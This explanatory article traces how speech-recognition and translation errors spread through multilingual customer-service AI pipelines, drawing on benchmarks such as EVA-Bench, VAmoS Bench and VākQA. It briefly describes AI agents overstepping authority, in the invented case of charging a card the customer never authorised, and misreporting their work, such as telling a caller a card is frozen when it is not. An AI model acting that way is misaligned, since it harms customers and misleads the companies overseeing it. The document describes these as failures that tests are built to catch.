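# How errors pass through speech recognition, translation and language models in multilingual customer service

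## What happens to a caller's words in a multilingual service call

Multilingual customer service means helping customers who speak a language that most of the company's staff do not. Providing it by phone has long been a staffing problem. According to CX Today's *Contact Center Weekly Roundup*, companies build pools of agents who speak the languages, outsource the calls, or push customers towards written channels, where translation is easier to manage. Some companies now use software instead. A speech recogniser turns the caller's speech into text, and a translation program, or translator, puts that text into another language. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, then produces an answer. A company can also connect the model to its own systems to look up orders or charge cards.

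Engineers call these programs a cascade when each one works from the output of the one before. The recogniser's text, called the transcript, is often the only record of the call that the later programs receive. If the transcript is wrong, they work from the wrong words, and their output may still look normal.

### One question, followed through the chain

Núria Vives, an invented customer, calls a company about a bill and asks in Spanish, "¿Me cobran sesenta euros hoy?" (are you charging me sixty euros today?). She is asking about a charge and has not authorized one. The table shows what happens to her sentence at each stage of an invented cascade.

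| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | The sound of "¿Me cobran sesenta euros hoy?" | "me cobran setenta euros hoy" |
| Translator, Spanish to English | The Spanish text | "They charge me seventy euros today" |
| Language model | The English sentence and the company's instructions | A note that the customer agrees to a 70-euro charge, and a command to charge her card |
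| Payment system | The command | A charge of 70 euros |
| Translator, English to Spanish, then speech synthesiser | The model's written reply | A spoken reply in Spanish |

The recogniser is the only stage that receives Núria's voice, and its transcript drops nearly all of her pitch, pauses and loudness. It also picks the wrong word between *sesenta* (sixty) and *setenta* (seventy), which differ by one consonant, and leaves out the question marks. Missing question marks matter more in Spanish than in English because a Spanish yes-or-no question can have exactly the same words in the same order as the matching statement. Speakers mark the difference with their voice and writers with punctuation, so without either, the question looks like a statement. A recogniser usually weighs several candidate wordings, but many systems pass on only the most likely one, with no indication of how close the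 others came.

This handover is common in working systems. *Model-Agnostic and Language-Agnostic Voice Pipeline Improvement for the Agriculture Domain* (2026) describes it in FarmerChat, an advice service to which farmers send recorded questions. The recognition provider rejects some clips for their length or noise, and later stages treat the transcripts of the rest "as if the farmer had typed it". No step in this production system checks whether a transcript is correct.

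The translator receives only the Spanish text. English normally marks a question by word order, so an English version has to be either a question ("Are you charging me") or a statement ("They charge me"). The verb *cobran* is also ambiguous, since it can mean "they charge" or, in polite address to a company, "you charge". In the example, the translator gets both wrong and turns a question to the company into a statement about a third party. The English is fluent, and a reader who sees only the English cannot tell that the Spanish was open to another reading.

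The English sentence then goes to the language model, along with the company's instructions and whatever came earlier in the call. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of voice agents from the software company ServiceNow, points out that the language model in a cascade never receives audio. "They charge me seventy euros today" does not express agreement, but it can be mistaken for agreement in a conversation about an unpaid bill, and the model in the example records that the customer agrees. The recogniser and the translator damaged the sentence, but the model introduced the word "agrees". Linguists call what an utterance does (asking, refusing, agreeing on a condition) its speech act. Here a request for information has turned into an authorisation, meaning clear permission for a stated action with stated values.

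The model then issues a tool call, a structured command to a company system, such as `charge_card(customer="N. Vives", amount=70, currency="EUR")`. The payment system can check that the card is valid and the amount is a number, but the command has no field to show that Núria was asking a question. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a test environment for customer service agents of this kind, gives a fair idea of what tools do. Its agent for a fictional bank has five: look up a customer, find a card by its last four digits, change a card's status, order a replacement, and update the delivery status. The benchmark grades the tool calls as well as the conversation, because an agent can tell a caller that her card is frozen without having frozen it, or reach the right final state in the database through a step it had no permission to take.

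Finally, the translator turns the model's English reply into Spanish, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. If the reply includes "setenta euros", Núria can object, although the charge has already gone through. If it is only "Done, your payment has gone through", she may take that as the answer to her question and find the extra ten euros on her bank statement. The synthesiser can also add errors. Bogavelli and colleagues found that most of the speech errors in the systems they tested were in the letters and digits of codes, and a caller who hears a wrong confirmation code can't tell from context that it is wrong.

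### Why the usual score misses this

The standard measure of a recogniser is its word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S is the number of substituted words, D the number deleted, I the number inserted and N the number the person spoke. Núria spoke five words and the recogniser got one wrong, so the rate for her question is 1/5, or 20 per cent. Over a call of 200 words with no other mistakes, the rate would be half a per cent. The missing question marks would not affect the rate, because scorers normally remove punctuation before they count.

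Word error rate gives every word the same weight, so a misheard "please" counts as much as a misheard amount. Key entities deserve more weight because they are the names, amounts, dates, codes and addresses on which the caller's request depends. Bogavelli and colleagues score them separately for this reason. They give the example of a confirmation code with one wrong character, which scores nearly perfectly on word error rate but is useless to the person who needs it.

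### Who, or what, acts on the words

How far the garbled version of Núria's question gets passed along depends on how the company has set up the call. There are three common arrangements.

Sometimes a person still takes the call and works from translations. On 2 February 2026, the German translation company DeepL put on general sale a service that transcribes live audio in the speaker's language and translates it into up to five others (DeepL, 2026). It named contact centres and outsourcing firms as the earliest adopters. Agents can read the transcript and translation and hear a translated voice. DeepL promotes the service as a way for companies to hire people who understand the product even if they don't speak the customer's language. DeepL's later voice-to-voice product follows the order already described, converting speech to text, translating the text and converting the translation back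 to speech, according to The Next Web's *DeepL launches real-time voice-to-voice translation in 40+ languages*.

A human agent who sees "They charge me seventy euros today" may well find the statement strange and ask the caller what she means. If the agent can hear the caller, they may even notice the rising pitch of a question without knowing any Spanish. But an agent who doesn't know Spanish has little chance of noticing *setenta* where the caller said *sesenta*, even with the Spanish transcript on the screen.

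In another arrangement, an AI agent takes the call in the caller's own language, without a translator. Zendesk (2026), which sells customer-service software, announced in April that it was extending its telephone agents to more than 60 languages in an early access programme. If such an agent runs as a cascade, the mistaken "seventy" remains, because that error occurs before any translation. But the model now receives "me cobran setenta euros hoy", which a Spanish reader could take either way, whereas the English translation had removed the ambiguity.

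An agent of this kind may also skip the transcript and use a direct-audio model, which takes in the sound itself, so the rise in Núria's voice at least reaches the program that has to interpret it. Meyer and colleagues say that such models can cut delays and keep acoustic information that intermediate text may lose, while the parts of a cascade are often easier to control or replace. Another reason to choose a cascade was that, until recently, native speech models with openly available weights could not make tool calls. *Building Enterprise Realtime Voice Agents from Scratch* (2026) names Qwen3-Omni as the first that could. Commercial models can also call tools during a conversation. One is GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced alongside a separate model for live speech translation that Deutsche Telekom is testing.

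A model that takes audio directly can still mishear a number. *From Text to Voice* (2026) compared typed requests, direct voice input and a cascade on the same tool-calling tasks, using synthetic speech for the spoken versions, and found that how much performance fell from typing to speech depended on the model. A recogniser followed by a strong text model sometimes came closer to typed-text performance than direct voice input did. Without a transcript, the company also has no written record of how the system interpreted the caller's words. FarmerChat's developers kept a transcript in every version they built, partly so that someone could score it.

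In the remaining arrangement, shown in the table, an AI agent works through English. ServiceNow's chat assistant documentation, *Localization options for Virtual Agent*, describes an imaginary company that fully localises French, German and Spanish. Polish, which has a smaller share of users, is automatically translated into English, and an English model works out the topic. The documentation warns that quality may vary. Oracle's chat assistant documentation, *Translation Services in Skills*, describes the same process "behind the scenes", with the answer translated back at the end. *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025) describes a research system for Hindi-speaking farmers that turns spoken questions into Hindi text and then English text. It gives consistency across languages as the reason for running everything on English. One model and one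 set of instructions can then serve everybody.

When a virtual agent works through translation, the customer's original wording can drop out of the working record. Knovvu's *Real-Time Translation*, the manual of another virtual agent, describes a program that translates what the user wrote before interpreting it and stores the translation in the variable for the user's last input. Any later step that reads that variable gets the English instead of the customer's own words. A caller can't tell an agent that works in Spanish from one that works through English, since both reply in Spanish.

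### A published system and its scores

Call Support Copilot, a University of Zurich system that helps human agents, has most of these parts, and its developers published a score for each one (Rakhmatillokhon, Rudshin and Luo, 2026). It uses freely available models, none of them a large language model, and processes uploaded recordings rather than live calls. A recogniser from the Whisper family produces the transcript, and if the language is German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian or Portuguese, a translator turns it into English. A classifier then sorts the request into one of 77 banking topics, such as a lost card or a double charge, while hand-written patterns pick out amounts, dates, reference numbers and merchants' names. A separate model estimates the caller's emotion from the sound. The program looks up the client by telephone number and shows the agent suggested actions, but it cannot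 charge a card itself.

The components' scores look good. The recogniser had a word error rate of 6.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2) on 50 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. On 50 German–English sentence pairs, the translator scored 42.98 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how far the wording overlaps with a human translation. The topic classifier correctly labelled 87.0 per cent of a standard set of customers' banking questions. The emotion model reached 91.7 per cent on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, but it was tested on only six clips, and the developers treat that figure as a sanity check.

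These figures can't be combined into an error rate for the whole system, mainly because no test item passed through two stages. The audiobook clips were in English and needed no translation, the German sentences were already written text, and the banking questions were typed. Each part therefore got clean input, and the translator and the classifier were never tested on a misheard number or a missing question mark. The developers ran recordings through the connected system only to time it (it took about 0.7 seconds per second of audio), and they say that they did not measure accuracy after recognition errors had spread to later stages.

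The units don't match either. A BLEU score of 43 does not mean that 43 per cent of the sentences were right, and little can be inferred from errors in 6.6 per cent of words about how many requests went wrong. The whole system could do better than these figures suggest, because a classifier can often find the right topic with a word missing. It could also do much worse. Rakhmatillokhon and colleagues report that the recogniser's errors fell mainly on archaic vocabulary, which is rare in service calls, and on proper nouns, which are very common in them. They also expect that a modest loss of recognition accuracy on accented or noisy calls could lead to wrong topics and misleading summaries, even with a classifier that does well on clean text. To find out how often, someone would have to play recorded calls in Spanish or German through the connected system and compare what appeared on the agent's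 screen with what the callers had asked for.

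## How errors carry from stage to stage, in calculation and in paired experiments

Component scores like those of Call Support Copilot don't measure how often a request gets through every stage intact. An engineer can calculate an estimate by assuming how the errors combine. Researchers can also measure it by running the same task twice, first with the correct text and then with the text an earlier stage produced.

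### Multiplying the stages

Suppose that a recogniser writes down 95 per cent of amounts correctly, a translator keeps 97 per cent of the amounts it receives, and a language model copies 96 per cent of them correctly into its tool call. (These figures are invented.) If nothing repairs a damaged amount, an amount has to get through all three stages, and its chance of doing so is

0.95 × 0.97 × 0.96 = 0.885.

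More than one amount in nine arrives wrong, although no single stage damages more than one in twenty. Many requests also depend on several key entities. For example, a caller who moves a payment may give a name, an account number, an amount and a date. If each has the same 0.885 chance of arriving intact, all four do so in 0.885⁴, or about 61 per cent, of calls.

This calculation assumes that no later step repairs a damaged value and that errors occur independently, but neither assumption is quite true of real calls.

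Checks can repair some errors. If Núria's account shows an unpaid bill of 60 euros, a program that compares the charge with the bill can detect that 70 euros does not match. If p is the chance that a value comes through the chain undamaged and r is the chance that a check restores a damaged one, the value ends up right with probability p + (1 − p)r. With p at 0.885 and r at 0.5, this probability is 0.942, and the share of calls with all four values right rises from 61 to 79 per cent.

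A repair step can also change correct values to wrong ones. A caller may want to pay 70 euros towards a 60-euro bill, and the program may "correct" the amount to 60. If the step wrongly changes a share f of the good values, the formula becomes p(1 − f) + (1 − p)r. With the figures above, the step does more harm than good once f passes about 6.5 per cent. The threshold is this low because good values outnumber damaged ones by nearly eight to one.

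Errors at different stages are often not independent, because they share a cause. An unusual surname is hard for both the recogniser and the translator. If every stage fails on the same names, the losses overlap, and survival could be as high as 0.95, the rate of the weakest stage. If the failures never overlap, the losses add up (5 + 3 + 4 = 12 per cent) and survival is 0.88. The product, 0.885, is close to this lower figure because multiplying and adding give nearly the same result when error rates are this small.

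These limits hold only if each stage's rate describes the input it receives in the chain. If the translator's 97 per cent comes from clean written sentences, as Call Support Copilot's translation score did, its rate on faulty transcripts may be much lower, and the chain's rate can fall below 0.88.

A bad telephone line is a different kind of shared cause, because it affects every value in the call. Suppose each value survives with probability 0.98 in the half of calls that are clear, and 0.79 in the half that are noisy. The average is still 0.885. But all four values survive in 92 per cent of the clear calls and 39 per cent of the noisy ones, or 66 per cent overall. More calls are free of errors than independence would suggest, and the errors are concentrated among the same callers. A company that looks only at the average will not see that people phoning from a busy street, or with an accent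 the recogniser handles badly, get much worse service.

### What a later stage can restore

Language models are good at guessing what a garbled sentence meant, so it is tempting to think that a strong enough model will clean up after a weak recogniser. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, sets a limit on this. Write X for what the caller said, Y for the transcript, and Z for anything that a later program produces from the transcript alone. Then

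I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. The later program's output can't reveal more about the caller's words than the transcript did.

Núria asks about *sesenta* (sixty) euros, and another customer asks the same question about *setenta* (seventy). If the recogniser writes *setenta* for both, the translator and the language model receive identical text and cannot tell the callers apart. However good these later stages are, their output will be wrong for one of the callers.

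A transcript can be wrong and still contain what a reader needs. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a smart-home user who said "Heat down", which the recogniser transcribed as "Feet down". That is an unlikely order for a smart home, so a clever reader could work out what the user meant, but the language model in the test produced a command to deactivate an object called "feet". The theorem gives only an upper limit, and real programs can stay well below it.

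The limit also applies only when a program works from the transcript alone. With new information, such as an unpaid bill, a delivery address on file or a second answer from the caller, the program can distinguish *sesenta* from *setenta*. A recogniser loses less information if it passes on its runner-up wordings, in what engineers call an N-best list.

### The same questions with correct and recognised text

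Experiments show how much of the loss later stages recover in practice. Most use question answering, which is easy to score, and several use synthetic speech, so they don't closely resemble service calls.

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, took 1,500 questions from a Korean reading test in which a passage contains the answer to each question. They used a speech synthesiser to read the questions aloud in a single voice and mixed in noise at seven levels. They then transcribed the audio with the recogniser Whisper-large-v3 and gave each transcript to four language models, together with the unaltered passage. The same models also answered the original written questions. Only the text of the question changed, so the difference between the two scores measures how much recognition errors affected the models' answers.

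The scores below are F1 scores, which measure from 0 to 1 how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. At 0 decibels the speech and the noise are equally strong, and at −10 the noise is much stronger.

| Input | Character error rate | F1, weakest model (SOLAR-10.7B) | F1, strongest model (EXAONE-3.5-32B) | Share of the written-question score that the four models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
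| Written question | – | 0.663 | 0.870 | 100% |
| Clean speech | 3.2% | 0.652 | 0.863 | 98–99% |
| Noise at +5 dB | 6.9% | 0.636 | 0.839 | 96–97% |
| Noise at 0 dB | 11.4% | 0.623 | 0.808 | 93–94% |
| Noise at −5 dB | 25.8% | 0.556 | 0.718 | 81–84% |
| Noise at −10 dB | 49.8% | 0.469 | 0.586 | 63–71% |

With clean speech the loss is tiny. With heavy noise it is large, but still smaller than the character error rate. When the recogniser got half the characters wrong, the models kept about two thirds of their score. The passage, which is outside information in the sense used above, probably explains much of this. In one of the study's examples the transcript says "first dynasty", but a reader who has the passage about the Qing dynasty's calendar can still guess what the speaker wanted to know. A customer's account record may help in the same way with some requests, such as a question about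 the latest bill, but it doesn't show how much money the caller wants to transfer.

Jung and Choi are most interested in the last column, which shows that noise lowered the four models' scores by similar proportions, even though the strongest model scored far higher than the weakest. They take this as a sign that the main problem is information lost at recognition, which a better language model cannot recover. The figures fit that interpretation but don't prove it. The four models might share a weakness at reading Korean text with recognition errors, and a fifth might do better with the same transcripts.

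Small transcription errors did a lot of harm. Jung and Choi collected 1,206 cases in which the transcript differed from the correct question by exactly one character. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the four models, had an F1 of 0.647 on these cases, against 0.819 on the full set of written questions. One wrong character can change the subject of a Korean question because each written character stands for a syllable, and many words of Chinese origin are built from one-syllable parts. Of the errors, 1,056 were in content words and 150 were in particles, the short endings that mark grammatical roles. The content-word errors did slightly more harm, with an F1 of 0.643 against 0.677 for particle errors.

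The drop from 0.819 to 0.647 probably overstates the effect of a one-character error, because the two scores come from different sets of questions. The questions Whisper got slightly wrong may also be harder to answer, and the researchers don't report a score for the correct versions of those same questions. They also left out every question containing a digit, to avoid problems converting digits into Korean script for the synthesiser, so the test largely omits the amounts and dates that matter most in a service call.

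As a simple remedy, the researchers then added a sentence to the instructions telling the model that the question came from a speech recogniser, might contain errors and should be read for its original intent. Averaged over the seven noise levels, F1 went from 0.738 to 0.730 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.775 to 0.780 for the larger Qwen2.5 model, from 0.791 to 0.789 for EXAONE and from 0.606 to 0.569 for SOLAR. This is roughly what the theory predicts, because the added sentence warns that some words may be wrong, which is true of any transcript, without identifying them. It may also have led SOLAR to "repair" questions that were fine.

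### Which damaged words matter

A question-answering score doesn't distinguish a misheard topic from a misheard name. The difference matters a lot in a company system, because a tool call needs both the right action and the right values.

Choi and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the Korean study, measured the two separately. They trained language models to turn spoken requests into structured commands, using recorded English speech. One of their test sets is SLURP, a collection of requests to a home assistant. A cascade built on a 7-billion-parameter model identified the user's intent in 91.2 per cent of requests when given correct text, and in 82.0 per cent when given transcripts of clean speech. Its F1 for entities, such as dates and kinds of music, fell much further, from 83.9 to 59.8. Part of that fall may come from spelling, since a value can count as wrong if the recogniser writes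 it differently from the answer key. But on a measure that gives credit for near matches, the score still fell from 86.0 to 70.2.

The experiments come closest to testing tool calls with the team's own set of 591 smart-home commands, each of which the system must convert into one of 42 functions with the right arguments. The 7-billion-parameter cascade got 93.9 per cent of them completely right from correct text, 89.7 per cent from clean speech, and 44.8 per cent when background babble (several people talking) was as loud as the speaker. Many of the failures would pass as normal commands in the system that receives them. When one user asked to turn off the screen brightness, the recogniser wrote "turn off this room privately", and the language model issued a valid command to switch off privacy mode.

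Correcting a transcript one kind of word at a time shows more directly which errors cause the harm. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025) did this in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, using English transcripts of meetings, interviews and court cases. They turned the transcripts into synthetic speech, added echo and office noise, and transcribed the result with a small Whisper model. They then corrected only the nouns, only the verbs or only the names, and gave each partly corrected version to four language models. The models had to summarise a conversation, answer questions about it, or label each utterance as a question, statement and so on.

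Repairing all the content words helps more than repairing a few names, so the researchers adjusted for the amount of repair. They divided the relative gain in the task score by the square root of the drop in word error rate, then averaged the result over the noise levels. A high figure means a large gain from fixing few words.

By this measure, repairing names helped question answering most with all four models. With GPT-4o-mini, names scored 0.31, nouns in general 0.21, verbs 0.09 and adverbs 0.07. Repairing names also helped summaries most with three of the four models, but with Llama-3.1-8B repairing nouns helped more. Verbs and adverbs mattered surprisingly little. A model can often infer a verb from the rest of a long conversation, but it can't recover a surname that the recogniser got wrong every time.

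The order changed for labelling utterances. Repairing function words (such as "do", "if" and "not") helped all four models, while repairing names helped GPT-4o-mini a great deal but made the other three slightly to clearly worse. This is weak evidence, because all four models were poor at the task even with perfect transcripts, but it agrees with earlier research on the role of function words in recognising speech acts. A service call needs both kinds of word to be transcribed correctly, because names and amounts determine what the company acts on and words like "if" and "not" determine whether it may act.

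Shapira and colleagues also looked for the word error rate at which each model's score first fell significantly below its score on perfect text. This rate ranged from 7 to 30 per cent for summaries and from 5 to 34 per cent for question answering. Error rates below these thresholds are not necessarily safe. The thresholds depend on the size of the test, because with more questions a smaller fall becomes statistically significant. The average score can also hold steady while a few answers go badly wrong, and in customer service those are the answers that lead to refunds and complaints.

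### Recognition and translation together

Unlike the experiments so far, *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) includes translation. It runs recognition, translation and answering in sequence and scores each step. The researchers collected 2,001 spoken quiz questions in Telugu, a language of southern India, from YouTube videos, so the speech is real. People checked the transcripts and translated the questions into English. The researchers then gave Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash the same questions as correct text, as transcripts from two recognisers, and as English from two translators. Gemini also graded the answers, from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (fully correct).

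With the better recogniser, 83.3 per cent of questions got the same grade from the transcript as from the correct Telugu text, while 11.9 per cent got a worse answer and 4.8 per cent a better one. One of the worse answers was to a question about what causes ringworm. The transcript read something like "Is Samar caused by hunting?", and Gemini answered "heat" instead of "fungus".

Translation lowered the grades more than recognition did. The average grade fell from 3.63 with correct Telugu text to 2.74 when Seamless, one of the translators, put that text into English. The whole drop of 0.89 comes from machine translation, since no recogniser was involved. When the researchers used the recognisers' transcripts as well, the grades were between 2.44 and 2.80.

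Because the experiment includes every combination of two recognisers and two translators, it also gives a rough answer to the question of how losses combine. The last two columns of the table work out what the single-stage scores would lead one to expect, either by adding the losses or by multiplying the share of the score that each stage keeps. (To multiply, one has to count from 1, since the worst answer gets a 1.)

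| Text that Gemini received | Grade | Expected if losses add | Expected if shares multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Telugu | 3.63 | | |
| Seamless transcript | 3.40 | | |
| IndicWhisper transcript | 3.09 | | |
| Correct Telugu, Seamless translation | 2.74 | | |
| Correct Telugu, Indic translation | 3.05 | | |
| Seamless transcript, Seamless translation | 2.51 | 2.51 | 2.59 |
| Seamless transcript, Indic translation | 2.80 | 2.82 | 2.87 |
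| IndicWhisper transcript, Seamless translation | 2.44 | 2.20 | 2.38 |
| IndicWhisper transcript, Indic translation | 2.61 | 2.51 | 2.63 |

With the better recogniser, the total loss almost exactly equals the sum of the separate losses, but with the weaker one it is clearly smaller. This is probably because the translator can't ruin a question that the recogniser has already ruined. The product rule allows for this and comes within 0.08 of the real grade in all four cases. Each average has a standard error of about 0.04, so gaps of that size don't mean much. The rule does reasonably well here, at least for average grades on quiz questions. It is unknown whether it also holds for amounts and names in service calls, because grades allow partial credit, which doesn't apply to errors such as charging the wrong card.

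A small change in the average can also hide many changes in individual answers. When Gemini received human translations of the questions into English, its average grade was 3.52, only 0.11 lower than with the Telugu versions, yet 18.8 per cent of the answers got worse and 16.5 per cent got better. Some of these changes may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on different days, but others were caused by the translation. A Telugu speaker who asks about "our" country's first satellite means India's, but the English question doesn't say which country, and Gemini answered "Sputnik". In a call centre, a better answer for one customer doesn't make up for a worse answer for another.

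Translation helped most of the smaller language models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.41 on correct Telugu text, 2.08 on the Seamless translation of it, and 1.87 on the English version with recognition errors added. This is consistent with the data processing inequality. The translator added no information about the question, but it put the question in a language that the model could read much better, and the gain outweighed the damage. A calculation that gives every stage a survival rate below one cannot represent this. Translation presumably also helps some of the English-based service agents described earlier, so removing the translator can make a weak agent worse.

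There are reasons to be careful with the grades. Akkiraju and colleagues compared Gemini's grades with those of five Telugu speakers on 400 answers to written Telugu questions. The rankings agreed well (a correlation of 0.86), but Gemini graded good answers too strictly and bad ones too leniently. This narrows the gap between good and bad answers, so the real losses may be larger. Quiz questions also depend on cultural knowledge more than most service calls do. Translation hurt the culture questions most, lowering their grade from 3.76 to 2.42. Geography questions did best after translation, which the researchers attribute to place names carrying over fairly reliably between languages.

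Word error rate was again a poor guide to the drop in answer quality. The two recognisers got 30 and 35 per cent of the words wrong, but the weaker one lowered answer quality by more than twice as much (0.54 against 0.23). Their character error rates, 10 and 22 per cent, matched these drops better. Telugu words are long, and a single wrong letter makes a whole word count as an error even if any reader would still recognise it.

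### Leaving out the transcript

If transcription loses information, a model that takes audio directly should do better than a cascade. In the Korean study, Jung and Choi compared a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes audio directly and builds on the same language model. The Omni model scored higher at every noise level, and its lead in F1 grew from 0.037 on clean speech to 0.112 at −10 decibels.

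Part of that lead is unrelated to the transcript. On clean speech the direct-audio model scored 0.850, while the cascade's language model scored only 0.819 even with the correct written question, so a perfect recogniser would not have closed the gap. The two models are related but not identical, and the direct-audio model seems to be better at this test. The growth of the lead under noise is better evidence of the transcript's effect. From clean speech to the worst noise, direct audio kept 74 per cent of its score and the cascade kept 64 per cent.

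The Telugu results are less favourable. When Gemini received the questions as audio, it averaged 3.28, above its score with the weaker recogniser's transcripts (3.09) but below its score with the better one's (3.40). One person asked for the state fruit of Telangana, and Gemini named a festival, apparently because the Telugu words for "fruit" and "festival" sound alike. A specialised recogniser trained on hundreds of hours of Indian speech may well recognise speech more accurately than a general model.

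In the command experiments, direct audio was better mainly at identifying the overall request. On SLURP with clean speech, the 7-billion-parameter direct-audio model beat the matching cascade by 4 percentage points on intent and 5 on entities. In heavy noise, its lead grew to 7 points on intent but shrank to less than 2 on entities. The 3-billion-parameter version had no clear lead on entities in noise. Choi and colleagues describe a request for rap music that the recogniser transcribed perfectly and the cascade interpreted correctly, but the direct-audio model took as a request for rock. The tests cover a single family of models, each trained once, so they can't show how general the pattern is.

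The widest comparison for translation is *The Effectiveness of Speech Modality Integration into LLMs* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a set of tests called Hearing to Translate. It compares six language models that take in audio with 12 cascades and four older systems that translate speech directly, across 13 language pairs. The cascades were the most reliable overall, but two of the newer audio models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched them and sometimes did better. On one standard set of sentences translated out of English, the best cascades scored 93.6 out of 100, Qwen3-Omni 94.4 and Voxtral 94.7. The researchers treat a difference of about 2 points as one people would usually notice. The other four audio models scored between 71.0 and 82.2.

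The same tests may show most clearly how much depends on the first stage. The researchers combined four recognisers with three translating language models to make 12 cascades. On a test set of YouTube clips, 30 to 50 seconds long and with background noise, the three language models scored 66.2, 64.9 and 63.9 with Whisper as the recogniser, and 36.6, 36.0 and 36.2 with Seamless. Changing the recogniser moved the score by nearly 30 points, compared with about 2 at most for changing the language model. On shorter and cleaner recordings the two recognisers were close, and on one set Seamless was ahead, so which one does better depends on the audio. But when a recogniser failed, none of the three language models could make up for it.

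These scores come from quality estimation software, which grades a translation without a correct one to compare it with. Papi and colleagues chose it because most speech collections have no reference translations. Like word error rate, it can rate a sentence highly when one amount in it is wrong.

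## Tests of how names, numbers and amounts are misheard and mistranslated

Names, amounts and codes are a small part of what callers say, and recognisers tend to get them wrong more often than ordinary words. One reason is that a recogniser scores each candidate wording on how well it matches the audio and how often such words occur together in its training data. When the audio is unclear, it usually picks the more common wording, which works for most words but not for rare names. *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* (2025) gives an example from a lecture on animal behaviour that mentions Seitz and Lorenz. Two recognisers both wrote "lawrence" for Lorenz, and for Seitz they wrote "zeitz" and "zaitz".

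Context gives a speech recogniser little help with numbers. In a call about a bill, "sesenta euros" (sixty) and "setenta euros" (seventy) are about equally likely, so the recogniser has to rely on the sound alone. English has similar pairs, such as "fifteen" and "fifty". *Digits micro-model for accurate and secure transactions* (2024) lists typical errors of the Whisper recognisers, including "sixty" for "sixteen" and "fine" for "nine".

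Telephone lines make these distinctions harder to hear. A conventional line carries only about 300 to 3,400 hertz, and much of the hiss that distinguishes an *s* from other consonants lies above that range. When Subedi (2026), in *SpeakPay*, filtered recordings of Nepali payment commands to the telephone range, the word error rate rose from 42.6 to 46.7 per cent. Moderate street noise had a larger effect, raising it to 54.4 per cent. These rates cover all words, so they don't measure how many more amounts were misrecognized.

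Spelling a name aloud removes whatever context the recogniser had. *Alphanumerics in speech recognition*, a page by Soniox, which sells recognisers, explains that any symbol can follow any other in a code and that the spoken names of letters are short and easily confused. In much of Latin America, the letter *v* is called "ve", which sounds the same as "be", the name of *b*. If a caller there spells "Vives" correctly, the recogniser cannot rule out "Bives".

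### From spoken words to digits

Callers say numbers as words, which software must convert to digits for payment systems. Engineers call this inverse text normalization. Some systems use a separate program to convert the finished transcript, and some recognisers learn to write digits directly. Either way, the software can misplace the boundary between two numbers even when it has recognised the digits. *MultiMed* (2024), a study of medical speech, reports "4 to 5" turning into "45".

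The software also has to decide whether to write a number word as digits. If a caller gives an address in Calle Dos de Mayo, a street in Madrid, a converter may write "2 de mayo", which looks like a date. *Dual-Form ASR* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this decision in Chinese on 772 recordings with numbers that should become digits, and 309 recordings containing 332 phrases that should stay as words, such as idioms and proper names.

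A rule-based converter working on a recogniser's transcript scored 89.7 out of 100 for numeric values but kept only 25.6 per cent of the protected phrases, such as idioms and street names, whose numbers should stay as words. A language model doing the same conversion scored 92.3 and kept 86.5 per cent. The team's own recogniser, which they trained to write numbers as digits or words on request, scored 94.9 and kept 95.2 per cent. Another recogniser, FunASR-Nano, also kept 95.2 per cent of the phrases but scored only 54.6 for numeric values. Leaving all numbers as words protects these phrases but also leaves amounts as words.

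In Subedi's payment experiment, one recogniser trained on general Nepali speech wrote amounts in words, such as "tin hajaar ek saya pacchis" for 3,125. The next program looked for digits, so it could not use even a correctly recognised amount. Subedi then trained a larger Whisper model on 303 spoken payment commands transcribed with digits, and tested it on 60 others. The model identified the kind of request 98 per cent of the time, but got the exact amount in only 54 per cent of cases and the exact recipient in 42 per cent.

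Many of the remaining mistakes were in the number of zeros. The model wrote 50,000 for 5,000 and 65,000 for 650,000, which Subedi links to the words *hajaar* (thousand) and *laakh* (hundred thousand). It also wrote 5,800 for 800. A payment program would accept any of these amounts. The model got everything right in 33 per cent of the commands. If errors in amounts and recipients had been independent, the figure would have been about 23 per cent, so the errors probably clustered in the same recordings. The test is small, the speakers worked from written prompts, and some may have contributed to both the training and test recordings, so a live service could do worse.

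### Counting the values instead of the words

One wrong amount in a twenty-word instruction gives a word error rate of only 5 per cent, and the effect is even harder to see over many recordings. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested English dictation in which only 183 of 10,776 words were names. Deepgram without its custom-vocabulary option had the largest gap between names and other words. It wrote names correctly 9.7 percentage points less often, which added only about 0.2 points to its word error rate. Much of the difficulty came from messages that people whispered or recorded next to a fan. In quiet recordings no system had a clear gap, perhaps because the names were familiar, such as Maria and Notion.

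*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) scores the values themselves. It uses 300 recordings in which 85 people read workplace messages in English. The messages contain 1,482 values of 26 types, including amounts, dates, email addresses and file paths. The researchers, who work for Besimple AI, gave the audio to 19 systems and used a language model to judge whether each value could be recovered exactly from the transcript. The table shows four of the systems, starting with the one that got the most words wrong.

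| System | Word error rate | Values recovered | Recordings with every value recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 8.2% | 90.9% | 68.7% |
| OpenAI gpt-live-transcribe | 5.9% | 91.8% | 68.7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 5.8% | 87.6% | 54.3% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro | 4.3% | 84.5% | 50.3% |

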